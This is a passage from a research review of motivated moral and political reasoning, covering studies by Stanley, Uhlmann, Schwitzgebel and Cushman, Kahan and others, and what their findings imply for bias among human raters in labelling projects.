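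The preference may also not be motivated. A person who thought hard about fracking last year and opposed it for good reasons should rate those reasons highly when they see them again. Stanley and colleagues tried to rule out this explanation. When they adjusted for prior knowledge and for how many of the reasons were new to the participant, the difference fell only from 3.58 to 3.12. Among the 234 people who said that no reason had influenced their first choice, it was still 2.83.

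Past deliberation therefore can't explain most of the preference, but a person's values might. Suppose someone cares more about animal suffering than about faster medical research. They will oppose animal testing on a gut feeling and then find the reasons about suffering compelling. Both responses follow from the same value, so the person need not be defending their initial judgment.

*Moral judgements of fairness-related actions are flexibly updated* lists several other effects that favour a first answer: people tend to stay with a previous decision, like an option more once they have chosen it, pay less attention to information that conflicts with a first impression, and adjust too little from a starting estimate. None of these effects requires a political motive. A stronger test would have some people rate the reasons before they take a position. Stanley and colleagues similarly suggest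 that people might weigh reasons more evenly if they did not have to state a position at the outset, because changing their mind would no longer mean admitting a mistake.

This matters when choosing the order of questions in a labelling project. A form that collects a verdict, asks for reflection and then allows revision has the same structure as these experiments, and the researchers suggest that this structure may make people defensive.

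### Did positions become more extreme?

People who kept their position after reading a balanced set of arguments became more confident in it, as one would expect from Kunda's review and the death penalty experiment. Their confidence rose by 0.36 points on the nine-point scale, and the rise was significant for every issue except animal testing. Reading only supporting reasons raised confidence by 0.73 points.

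Reading only opposing reasons lowered people's confidence by 0.11. Opposing reasons alone did not make people more confident on any issue, which counts against the idea that challenging people's views "backfires" and strengthens them.

Stanley and colleagues call the rise in confidence after reading both sides a polarization effect, but their analysis leaves out the 85 people who switched sides. On a scale from −9 (opposes the policy with full confidence) to +9 (supports it with full confidence), the 915 people who didn't switch moved away from the middle by an average of 0.36 points, or about 329 points in total. The switchers moved in the opposite direction, through the middle. They would cancel the whole outward movement if they moved an average of 3.9 points, which is about the distance from a confidence of 2 on one side to a confidence of 2 on the other.

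Most of them probably travelled further. If so, the people who first supported a policy and the people who first opposed it ended up slightly closer together on average, although those who kept their position had, on average, become a little surer of it. (Some of the switches may have been careless answers, which would exaggerate the convergence.)

The overall split of opinion also hardly moved. On the four issues other than the gold standard, support changed by less than two percentage points after participants read both sides. A project that collected yes-or-no labels would have seen little change after its raters reflected, while one that asked for confidence would have seen a small average rise among those who kept their position.

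The researchers compared supporters and opponents of each policy rather than Democrats and Republicans, so their figures don't measure a partisan gap. Partisans may respond to their surroundings as well as to the arguments. *Evidence Can Change Partisan Minds but Less So in Hostile Contexts* (Kim, 2025) reports two survey experiments on when partisans resist unwelcome information, with the main result stated in the title.

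### Principles that change with the victim

In Stanley's experiments, the researchers supplied the reasons. People who have to justify a verdict on their own often appeal to a general principle, and they may choose the principle to suit the verdict. Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues (2009) tested this in *The motivated use of moral principles*, using two principles that philosophers often contrast. Consequentialists hold that an act is right if it produces the best results, so killing one person to save many can be right. Deontologists hold that some acts, such as killing an innocent person, are wrong even when they would produce better results.

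The researchers first asked 238 students which facts about a victim should matter when deciding whether to harm someone for a greater good. 87% said race should not matter, and the same percentage said nationality should not matter. Liberals and conservatives did not differ reliably on either question.

In the main experiment, 88 students read about a man who throws a large stranger in front of a trolley to save 100 people trapped in a bus. In one version, the stranger is Tyrone Payton and the people on the bus are members of the New York Philharmonic. In the other, he is Chip Ellsworth III and they are members of the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. The researchers expected readers to assume that Tyrone was Black and Chip was white. Participants then rated whether the act was justified and how much they agreed with general statements, such as that it is sometimes necessary to let an innocent person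 die to save more people.

Liberals endorsed consequentialism less when the victim was Tyrone, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. The more conservative students gave similar answers for both men. Liberals again showed the difference, about half as large, when 176 participants considered a different dilemma, in which someone must throw an injured man off an overloaded lifeboat. When the researchers asked some of these participants whether they would have answered differently if the victim had been of another race, 92% said no.

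Conservatives showed the same flexibility when the story appealed to their own loyalties. Early in the Iraq War, 144 students read a third dilemma, in which military leaders order an attack that they know may kill innocent civilians. Conservatives were about 0.7 points more accepting of the deaths when American forces killed Iraqi civilians than when Iraqi insurgents killed American ones. Liberals' answers did not differ reliably. Both sides, then, relied on the principle "sometimes a few must die for the many" only when they were comfortable applying it to the victims.

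The samples are small, and most of the key results barely reach statistical significance. The "conservatives" in the trolley experiment were conservative by the standards of a Californian campus, since the average participant was left of centre. Still, in each story, one political group showed a bias in the direction the researchers predicted, based on a feature that almost everyone called irrelevant.

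#### When the same people judged both versions

The researchers then gave 38 students both trolley stories, one after the other, in varying order. Liberals did not answer the two stories differently, as they would have if they sincerely believed that a Black man's life should count for more. The correlation between the two sets of answers was 0.98, and 24 students gave exactly the same ratings twice. Every participant wrote that race should not be a factor.

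Uhlmann and colleagues conclude that seeing both versions eliminated the biased use of the principle. It eliminated the difference between a person's two answers, but the answers themselves were still biased. Liberals who first read about Tyrone rejected sacrificing him and then rejected sacrificing Chip as well. Those who first read about Chip were more accepting of the sacrifice and remained so for Tyrone. The victim's race still influenced the first verdict, and people then repeated that verdict to be consistent.

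The evidence for this order effect is weak. The reported statistics appear to count each student's two nearly identical answers as separate observations, which would overstate the evidence. If the effect is real, though, checking raters for fairness by showing them matched cases could miss bias, because raters may remember their first answer and repeat it. Giving the two versions to different raters would reveal the bias.

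These experiments show that people apply principles selectively when they think at an ordinary pace. None of them asked participants to think harder or gave them less time, so they don't show whether reflection would reduce or increase this selectivity.

### When reflection moves a verdict

Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012) found a case where reflection did change moral judgments. Participants read the story of Julie and Mark, siblings whose behaviour most people condemn, along with either a weak or a strong argument that the behaviour was acceptable. Some gave their verdict immediately, and others were required to think about the argument for two minutes first. The strong argument led to more lenient judgments than the weak one, but only among participants who had taken the two minutes. Time to think therefore helped people respond to the quality of an argument, even when its conclusion was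 unwelcome.

Later online experiments partly support this result. Participants considered one of two dilemmas in which killing one person saves five: diverting a trolley with a switch, or pushing a man off a footbridge into its path. Most people accept the switch and reject the push, and the footbridge is thought to evoke the stronger intuition. In three experiments with between 800 and 1,001 participants each, people who read arguments against the usual verdict on the switch moved away from it. Arguments against the usual verdict on the footbridge had a reliable effect in only one of the three.

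Waiting two minutes without any arguments had no effect. In the switch case, reading arguments against the usual verdict and then waiting had a slightly larger effect than reading them and answering at once, but the difference was barely significant. So most of the effect came from the opposing arguments, and extra time added a little once people had read them. This differs from the 2012 result, where a strong argument was no more persuasive than a weak one until people had time to consider it.

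#### Thinking about reasons before deciding

Stanley's participants had all committed to a decision before they read the reasons. An instruction to reflect before giving a label comes before people commit. Ng, Luke and Gawronski (2023) tested this kind of instruction in *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*. They asked one group to think carefully about reasons that would justify each answer, and this group expected to explain some of its decisions afterwards. They asked the other group to go with its gut reaction. Both groups then judged 48 dilemmas (12 scenarios in four variants each).

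The variants allowed the researchers to separate influences that an ordinary trolley problem mixes together. Someone who refuses to push the man may care about the rule against killing, care little about the number of lives saved, or simply prefer to do nothing. The action would therefore cause harm in some variants and prevent it in others. Its benefits were greater than its downsides in half of the variants and smaller in the other half.

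The researchers analysed the answers with the CNI model, which estimates three probabilities. A person answers according to consequences with probability C. If not, they follow the relevant moral norm with probability N. If neither decides the matter, they choose inaction with probability I. For a dilemma like the trolley problem, where a norm forbids an action that would do more good than harm:

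probability of accepting the action = C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

With invented values of C = 0.25, N = 0.2 and I = 0.5, the result is 55%. If reflection doubled N to 0.4 and lowered I to 1/3, the result would still be 55%. Answers to an ordinary trolley question would not change, even though people had become twice as likely to follow the norm when consequences did not determine their answer.

In the first experiment, the two groups did not differ on the trolley-type dilemmas. Over all three experiments, however, thinking about reasons raised N, the measure of sensitivity to moral norms. The final samples were 165, 249 and 503 people, according to PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*. The effect did not depend on how long people took to answer, and the third experiment included a group that paused to think about their intuitions instead of reasons.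 Ng and colleagues conclude that the content of reflection matters as well as its amount. Thinking about reasons pushed people towards following moral rules, whereas the dual-process theory of moral judgment predicts that reflection pushes them towards saving more lives.

This is evidence that reflection before a decision has an effect, but a higher N doesn't necessarily mean less bias. Someone who attends more closely to moral norms could apply them more evenly, or could apply the ones their party cares about more strictly. The researchers compared instructions and did not test whether liberals' and conservatives' judgments diverged.

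Giving reasons in advance seems to matter less for political opinions. Blumenau, in *Does Reason-Giving Affect Political Attitudes?*, asked some respondents to give reasons before stating their opinions on six issues in British politics. The effects were very limited, although prominent theories predict that giving reasons makes opinions more ideologically consistent, less polarized and more stable. Longer, more structured reflection may have a larger effect. *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition* reports that a moral philosophy course changed students' moral views, compared with students on other courses. But a term of teaching supplies arguments that students would not have found alone, so this result provides little evidence about the effect of a one-line instruction.

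### How people explain keeping or revising a verdict

People sometimes change a moral verdict without having found a better reason. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, participants judged the same dilemmas on three occasions. Most changes between the first two occasions did not last, and those who had changed once were more likely to change again. Scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test did not predict who would change. Only a small proportion of the changes came from participants who said they had changed because they had thought more or talked to others. Some of the change that looks like an effect of reflection in a before-and-after comparison is therefore likely to be ordinary inconsistency, and a study without a comparison group will overstate the effect of thinking.

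Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, used 135 conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they are at fault, for example for not telling a partner that they are a millionaire. Each of 2,159 participants judged two conflicts and rated their confidence. Some then saw what share of Reddit users agreed with them, some saw how certain the users on each side had sounded, and some saw both. A comparison group instead picked a topic for the conflict. Everyone then judged again and could explain in writing why they had changed or kept their answer.

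Some participants saw how Reddit users had divided, while a comparison group did not. Neither group read any arguments. Participants who saw the division changed their verdict or became less confident in it in 15.9% of judgments, compared with 5.3% in the comparison group. Seeing the division also made other participants more confident. Among judgments that had room to become more confident, 25.9% did so, compared with 8.6% in the comparison group.

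In their written explanations, participants mentioned the division of opinion most often, and they mentioned the certainty of people who agreed with them more often than that of people who disagreed. Their behaviour was similar. When the display included both the division and the certainty, participants were less likely to weaken their verdict if their own side sounded certain, while the other side's certainty had no clear association with change. Chen and colleagues point out that this could help a minority resist pressure but could also protect a mistaken verdict from correction.

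People can misidentify what caused their judgments, so the participants' explanations would be weak evidence alone, but here they match what the participants did. They also suggest that raters who say they reconsidered a case may have been responding to what others think. If a labelling tool showed raters the majority verdict and invited them to think again, it would be impossible to tell from the labels whether reflection or the majority's view had influenced them.

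### Biased weighing and a wider partisan gap

The evidence for biased weighing is fairly good. People in both of Stanley's studies, and in Ahmadi's, preferred reasons that supported their first choice, even if they said no reason had led them to it. Part of that preference may come from values that also shaped the first choice. This explanation is less likely to apply to the experiments by Uhlmann and colleagues, because participants rejected race as a reason but still answered differently depending on race. However, those experiments had much smaller samples.

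Evidence that reflection widens the gap between two sides is much weaker. Only the political study found any sign of this. Confidence rose by about a third of a point among people who had not changed their minds, but the people who switched probably outweighed that rise. Biased weighing can also leave the gap unchanged, if each side dismisses the other's reasons and keeps its position. None of these experiments compared liberals and conservatives with and without reflection, as a test of amplification would require.

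## Philosophers and judges as trained reasoners

Most participants in the experiments by Stanley, Uhlmann and their colleagues were online workers or students. Moral philosophers, by contrast, spend their careers testing principles against cases, and judges have to set their politics aside at work. If such training protected judgments from irrelevant influences, a labelling project could hire trained raters or teach its raters some of the same habits.

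Many philosophers treat their reactions to imagined cases as evidence for or against moral theories. When experiments showed that irrelevant details sway lay people's reactions, some philosophers replied that experts would do better. The Daily Nous guest post *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* calls this reply the "expertise defense".

### The order of the cases

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested the expertise defence with pairs of moral cases. One pair was the trolley dilemmas Switch and Push, in which killing one person saves five. In Switch, someone diverts the trolley onto a sidetrack, and in Push, someone shoves a man into its path. Participants rated each act on a seven-point scale from extremely morally good to extremely morally bad. Some read Switch first and others Push first.

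The participants were professional philosophers, other academics and non-academics. The table shows the share of each group that rated the two acts as equally good or bad. The figures come from Schwitzgebel (2011), published while the paper was forthcoming.

| Group | Switch first | Push first |
|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% |
| Academics in other fields | 55% | 71% |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
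| Philosophy PhDs who specialise or are competent in ethics (91 people) | 50% | 75% |

People who read Push first tended to condemn it and then rate Switch as similarly bad. People who read Switch first tended to accept it but did not then accept Push. This order effect was at least as large among philosophers as among everyone else, though the small differences between groups could easily be due to chance. Cases about moral luck (a drunk driver who hits a tree or a girl) and about acts and omissions (taking a drowning person's life vest or failing to offer one) gave similar results. The figures are compatible with order having no effect on most philosophers, as Schwitzgebel accepts.

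Order effects are not always irrational. Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood point out that people may learn something from the first case that properly changes their view of the second. Schwitzgebel (2015) replies that experts are unlikely to learn anything new about the trolley problem from a short questionnaire. Horne and Livengood also note that order affects perception, yet nobody concludes that we should stop trusting our eyes. Schwitzgebel agrees that the size of the effect is what matters, and puts it at 10 to 20% of opinion in the moral cases he and Cushman tested.

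### A principle that follows the verdict

Near the end of the questionnaire, participants considered the doctrine of double effect, which holds that using someone's death as a means to a good outcome is worse than causing it as a side effect. Many philosophers use the doctrine to explain why Push is worse than Switch. Pushing the man uses his death to stop the trolley, whereas the death on the sidetrack does nothing to save the five.

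Among philosophers who read Switch first, 62% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who read Push first. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) also reports that endorsement was 70% when the orders of the trolley and moral luck cases both encouraged people to judge the paired cases differently, and 28% when both encouraged people to judge them alike. Among the ethics PhDs, the figures were 62% and 29%.

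This is evidence of rationalization because the philosophers answered the question about the doctrine after they had all judged the same cases. The order of those cases is no reason to accept or reject a moral principle. If the philosophers had derived their verdicts from a settled view of the doctrine, order should not have changed the verdicts or the view. Most likely, order affected the verdicts, and some philosophers then endorsed whichever principle fitted the verdicts they had just given.

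A reader of Schwitzgebel's blog objected that this may simply be good method, since some philosophers think we should work out our principles from our judgments of cases. Schwitzgebel answered that a principle adopted this way could be true. But the order of the cases influenced the principle the philosophers ended up with, and they would not accept that order as a good reason for their verdicts.

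Non-philosophers' answers about the doctrine did not follow their verdicts in this way. Schwitzgebel suspects that many of them did not see how the abstract principle related to cases from much earlier in the questionnaire. If he is right, training helped the philosophers rationalize, because they knew which principle would support their verdicts. However, the evidence for this is not very strong, because the 42-point gap relies partly on a result that Schwitzgebel and Cushman noticed only afterwards. They had not predicted that the order of the moral luck cases would affect endorsement of double effect.

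### Telling philosophers to reflect

The philosopher Regina Rini found the order effects puzzling. Peter Singer, for example, would not need to work out whether it is consistent to save a drowning child but give nothing to the distant poor, because he has written about the question for over forty years. Philosophers who know the trolley problem should likewise remember the answers they settled on years ago, whatever order the questions come in. Rini suggested that the participants who showed order effects had never settled on an answer, or gave different answers at different times. This would threaten philosophical method only if those people also claim that their intuitions are reliable.

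Schwitzgebel and Cushman designed a second study partly to answer an early version of this criticism. For *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), they recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields. They asked participants whether they had already known the cases, had held a stable opinion about them, and considered themselves experts on the issues.

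The researchers asked a random half of the participants to reflect by thinking of arguments for and against the position that first attracted them, and by considering how they would respond to variants of the case or to different descriptions of it. These participants also had to wait at least 15 seconds after reading each case before answering. Everyone judged Switch and one other case, either Push or a new case called Drop, in which someone pulls a lever to drop a person through a trapdoor into the boxcar's path.

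The order of the scenarios again affected judgments. On the seven-point scale, where 4 means neither good nor bad and higher is worse, participants gave flipping the switch an average of 3.2 (mildly good) when it came first and 4.2 (slightly bad) when it came second. When Switch came first, 24% rated Push and Switch equally, compared with 45% when Push came first. For Drop and Switch, the figures were 46% when Switch came first and 70% when Drop did.

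Participants told to reflect seem to have done so. They spent a median of 98 seconds on the first case, compared with 49 seconds in the other group. They were less likely to rate their two cases equally (39% against 54%), and they judged Drop in particular more harshly. This is consistent with the finding by Ng and colleagues that thinking about reasons makes people more sensitive to moral rules. But although reflection changed people's verdicts, it did not measurably reduce the effect of case order, which is irrelevant to the verdict, among either philosophers or other academics.

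Of the philosophers, 77% said they already knew the trolley problem and the doctrine of double effect, 40% said they had held a stable opinion, and 20% claimed expertise, but none of these groups was less susceptible to the order of the cases. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26% rated the cases equally when Switch came first and 56% when it came second, compared with 42% and 52% of other philosophers. This suggests that specialists were more susceptible, but the difference between the two groups was not quite significant, and it was one of many comparisons. Rini doubts the measure of stability, since few professionals want to describe their own opinions as unstable.

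The study doesn't rule out a modest benefit from reflection. Across the whole sample, the odds of rating the two cases equally were about 2.6 times higher when Push or Drop came first. Given the statistical power they report, Schwitzgebel and Cushman would almost certainly have detected a large reduction in this effect, such as odds 3.9 times higher without the instruction to reflect and 1.7 times higher with it, but they could have missed a smaller one.

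The researchers also varied the wording of a choice between a safe rescue plan and a gamble. In one version, a disease threatens 800 people, and participants can save 200 for certain or take a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Among philosophers, 32% chose the gamble when the options described how many people would be saved, and 79% chose it when they described how many would die, although the outcomes were the same. The figures for other academics were 43% and 83%. Reflection didn't reduce this effect, even though the instruction specifically mentioned other ways of describing the case.

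The result about principles did not replicate. Philosophers endorsed double effect at almost the same rate whether Switch came first (59%) or second (62%). The second questionnaire omitted the moral luck cases and placed the rescue problems before the question about the doctrine, which may have weakened the effect of case order on endorsement. Only 66 philosophers took a version close to the original, which is too few to settle the matter. The evidence that order influences verdicts is therefore much stronger than the evidence that experts then choose principles to match.

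### Judges and politically charged statutes

None of these biases is political, but Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) tested judges for political bias directly. In *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, they gave problems about the meaning of statutes to 253 state judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public.

Earlier researchers had mostly examined real rulings and found that a judge's ideology helps predict them. Kahan and colleagues argue that this evidence exaggerates the role of politics. People rarely go to court over a dispute whose outcome is obvious, so judges disproportionately decide uncertain cases. Even if judges of every political persuasion would agree on nearly all disputes, researchers would mainly see the few on which they disagree.

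The researchers measured participants' values rather than their party affiliation. One scale measured whether people favour clear social hierarchies or equality, and the other whether they think individuals or the community should be responsible for people's wellbeing. The legal problems included politically sensitive details that should not affect the answer. In one, participants decided whether an officer had broken a statute by alerting a family-counselling centre. Some read that the centre was pro-choice and others that it was pro-life.

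Kahan and colleagues describe modest but visible divisions among the public on this problem. When the centre was pro-choice, 52% of egalitarian individualists and 53% of hierarchical communitarians thought the officer had broken the law. When the centre was pro-life, the two groups diverged, and 60% of egalitarian individualists thought so.

The judges' and lawyers' answers on the statutes did not vary with their values. The law students' answers did, only modestly less than the public's. But on the risks of climate change and of legalising marijuana, the judges split along the same cultural lines as the public.

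### Why the judges agreed

The result is hard to reconcile with a simple version of Kahan's own theory of identity-protective cognition, which predicts that strong reasoners will be especially polarized. An earlier sample of 250 state judges averaged 1.23 out of 3 on the Cognitive Reflection Test, compared with about 0.65 for the general public. If stronger reasoning always amplified partisanship, judges should have disagreed about the statutes more than the public did.

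Kahan and colleagues explain the agreement with what the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn called "situation sense". Through years of practice, lawyers and judges learn to recognise types of dispute and notice the features that matter for resolving them, much as an experienced doctor recognises a disease from a pattern of symptoms. A judge who reads about the counselling centre attends more to what the statute prohibits than to the centre's position on abortion. This skill is partly unconscious and specific to legal work, which would explain why it did not help with questions about climate change.

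An older experiment by Richard Redding and Dickon Reppucci supports the same conclusion. They showed judges and law students research on whether the death penalty deters crime. Both groups' personal views were related to whether they treated the research as decisive for the constitutionality of the death penalty, but only the students' views were related to whether they would admit it as evidence. Admissibility is a narrower question, and judges have more practice with it than students do.

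Training is not the only possible explanation. The researchers could not randomly assign people to legal careers, and those who become judges may differ from others to begin with. The law students' answers are some evidence against this second explanation, since the students had already chosen law and completed at least a semester but were still divided. Judges may also have been more eager than other participants to appear impartial, because they knew from the invitation that the study was about legal reasoning.

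The study also covers only legal questions on which judges share an understanding of the rules. Some statutes contain broad terms that judges must interpret using their own values. The Sherman Act, for example, prohibits any "restraint of trade". Justice William Douglas thought this protected a decentralised economy, while Robert Bork thought it should protect consumers' welfare. Kahan and colleagues regard such disagreement as a legitimate part of legal reasoning, but anyone collecting labels can still get different verdicts from two careful people who apply the same words, in line with their politics.

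### From experts to ordinary raters

Order effects are likely to carry over to ordinary raters, because the non-academics in the 2012 study showed them too. Paid raters often judge several similar cases in quick succession, as the experiments required. One of Schwitzgebel's readers objected that the experiments are artificial because philosophers almost never do this, but that objection applies less to raters. Randomising the order of the cases is probably the best protection, because no single order would then shape every label. Telling raters to pause and consider variants seems less promising, because it did not measurably help philosophers.

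These experiments do not show whether reflection polarizes raters. The order of the cases moved people's verdicts towards consistency with the previous case, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman did not compare the political left and right. A partisan rater might choose principles to defend a political verdict, as some philosophers seem to have done for verdicts shaped by case order, but this is only an analogy.

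The study of judges is more directly about political bias, but ordinary raters are more like the members of the public in that study than the judges. The public divided according to their values on the same statutory problems the judges read, and so did students with some legal training. Clear guidelines may therefore not produce neutral labels unless raters also get long practice in applying them. Practice is most likely to help with narrow questions, such as whether a message meets a written definition of a threat. It is less likely to help with whether an abortion law is wrong, because raters have no statute to apply, and the judges were also divided on contested issues outside their legal work.

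Kahan and colleagues did not vary how long or how carefully people thought, so their results don't show that reflection made the judges neutral. They attribute much of that neutrality to trained perception, which a rater cannot acquire by thinking harder about a single case.

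## The motivated numeracy experiment and its replications

The public divided only modestly over the statutes that Kahan's judges read, but Kahan expects much deeper division over facts that people associate with a political side. His best-known evidence comes from *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017), which asked 1,111 American adults to work out what a small table of numbers showed. Politics made no meaningful difference to the answers when the table was about a skin cream. When the same numbers were about gun control, liberals and conservatives gave different answers, and the gap was widest among those who were best with numbers.

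The researchers had circulated these results as a working paper in 2013, and the finding attracted much attention. At least twelve later papers have tested it. Most found that politics biases how people read the numbers, but only one independent team clearly confirmed that the bias is larger among more numerate people.

### Two explanations for a divided public

Kahan and colleagues wanted to know why citizens disagree about facts that evidence can settle, such as whether banning concealed weapons increases crime. One common explanation, which they call the science comprehension thesis, is that the public can't follow the evidence. On this view, people know little science and rely on quick impressions, so they overreact to vivid dangers and believe misleading claims. If so, people who reason better should disagree less. Supporters of this view typically recommend better science education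 or leaving decisions about risk to expert regulators.

The rival explanation, identity-protective cognition, starts from what a person gains or loses by holding a belief. One citizen's opinion about climate change has practically no effect on the climate, because a single voter or consumer can't change policy. But people may lose trust, reputation or even work if their opinion offends those around them, so they have good reason to read the evidence as their group does. Kahan and colleagues call this "expressively rational" for the individual, but they think it harms society, because citizens who all reason this way take longer to agree on facts that affect everyone's safety.

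The theory applies to only a small number of facts. Americans are not divided over whether antibiotics work against bacterial infections, and on such questions Kahan and colleagues expect people with more scientific skill to make better decisions. When a factual claim becomes a sign of loyalty, everyone has the same motive to reach their group's conclusion, but skilled people are better at finding support for it in complicated evidence. The wish to belong gives people what Kunda calls a directional goal.

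Both explanations predict that more numerate people will do better on a question with no political content. On a political question, the science comprehension thesis predicts that the partisan gap shrinks as numeracy rises, while identity-protective cognition predicts that it grows.

### A table with two tempting shortcuts

One version of the problem describes a trial of a new cream for skin rashes. Some patients used the cream for two weeks and others did not, and the researchers counted how many in each group got better or worse. Participants saw only these four counts and had to decide whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better, or more likely to get worse, than people who didn't. A careful reader would also calculate the totals and percentages below.

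| | Rash got worse | Rash got better | Total | Share who got better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 298 | 25% |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 | 128 | 16% |

Most patients got worse with or without the cream, but 25% of users got better, compared with 16% of non-users. The correct answer is therefore that users were more likely to get better.

Most people take a shortcut instead. Some look only at the top row, see that 223 users got worse and 75 got better, and conclude that the cream is harmful. They don't check the people without the cream, a larger share of whom got worse. Others compare the 223 users who got worse with the 107 non-users who got worse and reach the same conclusion, overlooking that the trial had more than twice as many users as non-users. Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that both shortcuts give the wrong answer.

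The researchers made three more versions from the same four numbers. One swaps the column headings, so that 223 users got better and 75 got worse, which reverses the correct answer. In the other two, a city government is considering a ban on carrying concealed handguns in public. The rows are cities with and without such a ban, and the columns show how many cities had more or less crime the next year. Each participant saw one of the four versions.

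| Subject | Heading above the 223 | What both shortcuts suggest | Correct answer | Who would welcome the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cream | Rash got worse | Users do worse | Users do better | Neither side |
| Skin cream | Rash got better | Users do better | Users do worse | Neither side |
| Gun ban | Crime increased | Crime rises with a ban | Crime falls with a ban | Liberal Democrats |
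| Gun ban | Crime decreased | Crime falls with a ban | Crime rises with a ban | Conservative Republicans |

The arithmetic is the same in all four versions, so any difference between liberals and conservatives on the gun tables should come from the topic. The skin cream versions show whether one side is better at the calculation.

The polling company YouGov recruited the participants. Kahan and colleagues combined party identification and ideology into one scale and called people on either side of its average "liberal Democrats" and "conservative Republicans", although some were close to the middle. They measured numeracy with nine word problems, including all three items from Frederick's Cognitive Reflection Test. On average, participants solved 3.7.

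### A wider gap among the numerate

Across all versions of the problem, 59% of participants chose the wrong answer, which is worse than guessing and suggests that many relied on a shortcut. On the skin cream tables, fewer than half of the people in the upper half of the numeracy scale answered correctly. The figure reached 75% only in the top tenth, who had solved seven or more of the nine numeracy problems. On the gun tables, 57% of the top tenth answered correctly.

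To estimate the partisan gap, Kahan and colleagues fitted a regression to everyone's answers and used it to predict how liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans, each one standard deviation from the political average, would do if they had solved either seven or three numeracy problems. Among those who had solved seven, partisans who would welcome the correct answer were 45 percentage points (±14) more likely to find it than partisans who would not. Among those who had solved three, the gap was 25 points (±10).

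The two gaps differ by 20 points, which is the estimated amplification. The margin of error is 16 points, so the data are compatible with an amplification of anywhere from 4 to 36 points. The estimate is imprecise partly because few people scored high in numeracy. About a tenth of the sample solved seven or more numeracy problems, and roughly half of those saw a skin cream table, which leaves about 55 highly numerate people who interpreted data on guns.

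Almost all the extra gap came from cases where people would welcome the correct answer. When the data showed that crime fell with a ban, highly numerate liberal Democrats were 32 percentage points more likely to see this than less numerate ones. When the data showed that crime rose, the difference between highly and less numerate conservative Republicans was 21 points. When the correct answer was unwelcome, the difference was 11 points for liberal Democrats and 3 for conservative Republicans, and neither figure was reliably different from zero. On average, the difference was about 27 points when the correct answer was welcome and 7 when it was unwelcome.

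So numerate partisans were no worse than other partisans at interpreting unwelcome data. They merely failed to gain much from their skill.

Unexpectedly, someone with average politics and average numeracy was 26 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the data showed crime rising with the ban than when they showed it falling. Kahan and colleagues suggest that many people across the political spectrum expected a gun ban not to work. If so, beliefs about the facts influenced the answers even among people without strong political leanings.

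### Calculating only when the first answer is unwelcome

Kahan and colleagues think that numerate people do the full calculation selectively. A numerate liberal who supports gun control might see the 223 under "crime increased", which at a quick look suggests that the ban failed. She dislikes that conclusion, so she compares the proportions and discovers that cities with a ban did better. If the 223 is under "crime decreased", a quick look confirms what she hoped, so she stops there and gets the answer wrong.

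A liberal who is poor with numbers also stops when the shortcut gives a welcome answer. When the answer is unwelcome, he may want to look again, but he is less likely to find the calculation that would support his view. Numerate people therefore do better than less numerate people only when the correct answer fits their politics, which widens the partisan gap.

Kahan and colleagues argue against the simpler explanation that partisans ignored the table and ticked the answer their side prefers. If that were so, less numerate partisans would have done as well as numerate ones whenever their side's answer was correct, but they did much worse. Many of them must have read the table, misunderstood it and given an answer that went against their own side.

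This is a good argument that people used the data, but weaker evidence that the numerate calculated selectively, because the researchers recorded only final answers, not who calculated and when. The motive is also an inference. Participants' friends would not see their answers to an online survey, so the theory has to assume that people protect their standing in the group even when it isn't at risk. Kahan and colleagues do assume something like this, describing the process as psychological self-defence that need not be conscious.

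If this account is right, the numerate liberal goes wrong because she stops reasoning too early when she likes the answer. Instructing her to think harder would reduce the bias if it made her check the table whether or not she liked the answer. If she followed the instruction only when something bothered her, the bias would stay the same or increase. The experiment doesn't show which would happen, because Kahan and colleagues measured numeracy and did not ask anyone to think harder.

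### The dispute over a small replication

In 2017, Cristina Ballarini and Steven Sloman reported in a conference paper that they had "failed to replicate" the motivated numeracy effect. They found a general political bias, but it was no stronger among the highly numerate. When participants had to consider competing interpretations of the data before answering, the highly numerate were more likely to adjust their answers.

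The psychologist Mark Brandt examined this claim in a guest post on the blog of Kahan's research group. He thinks a convincing replication should follow the original method closely and have high statistical power (a good chance of detecting the effect if it exists). Ballarini and Sloman tested 66 students, of whom 1%, or about one person, were conservative. Motivated numeracy is a claim about how the gap between liberals and conservatives changes with numeracy, and that gap can't be estimated with one conservative. Sloman argued that the small sample was partly offset because each student solved several problems, while Kahan's participants solved one. Brandt replied that extra problems per person make it easier to compare problems, but not to compare people with different politics or numeracy.

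*Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, reproduces the emails that followed. Kahan asked the two researchers to remove the claim from their paper. Ballarini agreed that they should have used a different phrase. Sloman accepted that they could have called the study a conceptual replication, which tests the same hypothesis with a different method. He also accepted that they could have included more people and more conservatives. But he stood by the report because they had expected Kahan's pattern and found the opposite. The post supports Kahan's objection to the wording.

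A reader commenting under the post explains why the wording matters with a classic teaching example. One researcher tests 60 people and gets a statistically significant result (p = 0.03). Another tests 20 people, gets a non-significant result (p = 0.25) and announces a failure to replicate. The two effects are almost the same size, but the second study was too small to measure its effect precisely. A non-significant result is therefore evidence against an earlier finding only if the new estimate is precise enough to exclude an effect of the original size.

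Kahan and his co-author Ellen Peters also wrote a formal reply in 2017. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) summarises their argument that a proper test needs a large sample reflecting the range of typical American citizens, and that the failures to replicate may have come from small samples of people who were easy to recruit. This is a fair objection to a study of 66 students, but several later tests were much larger.

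### Other topics and other countries

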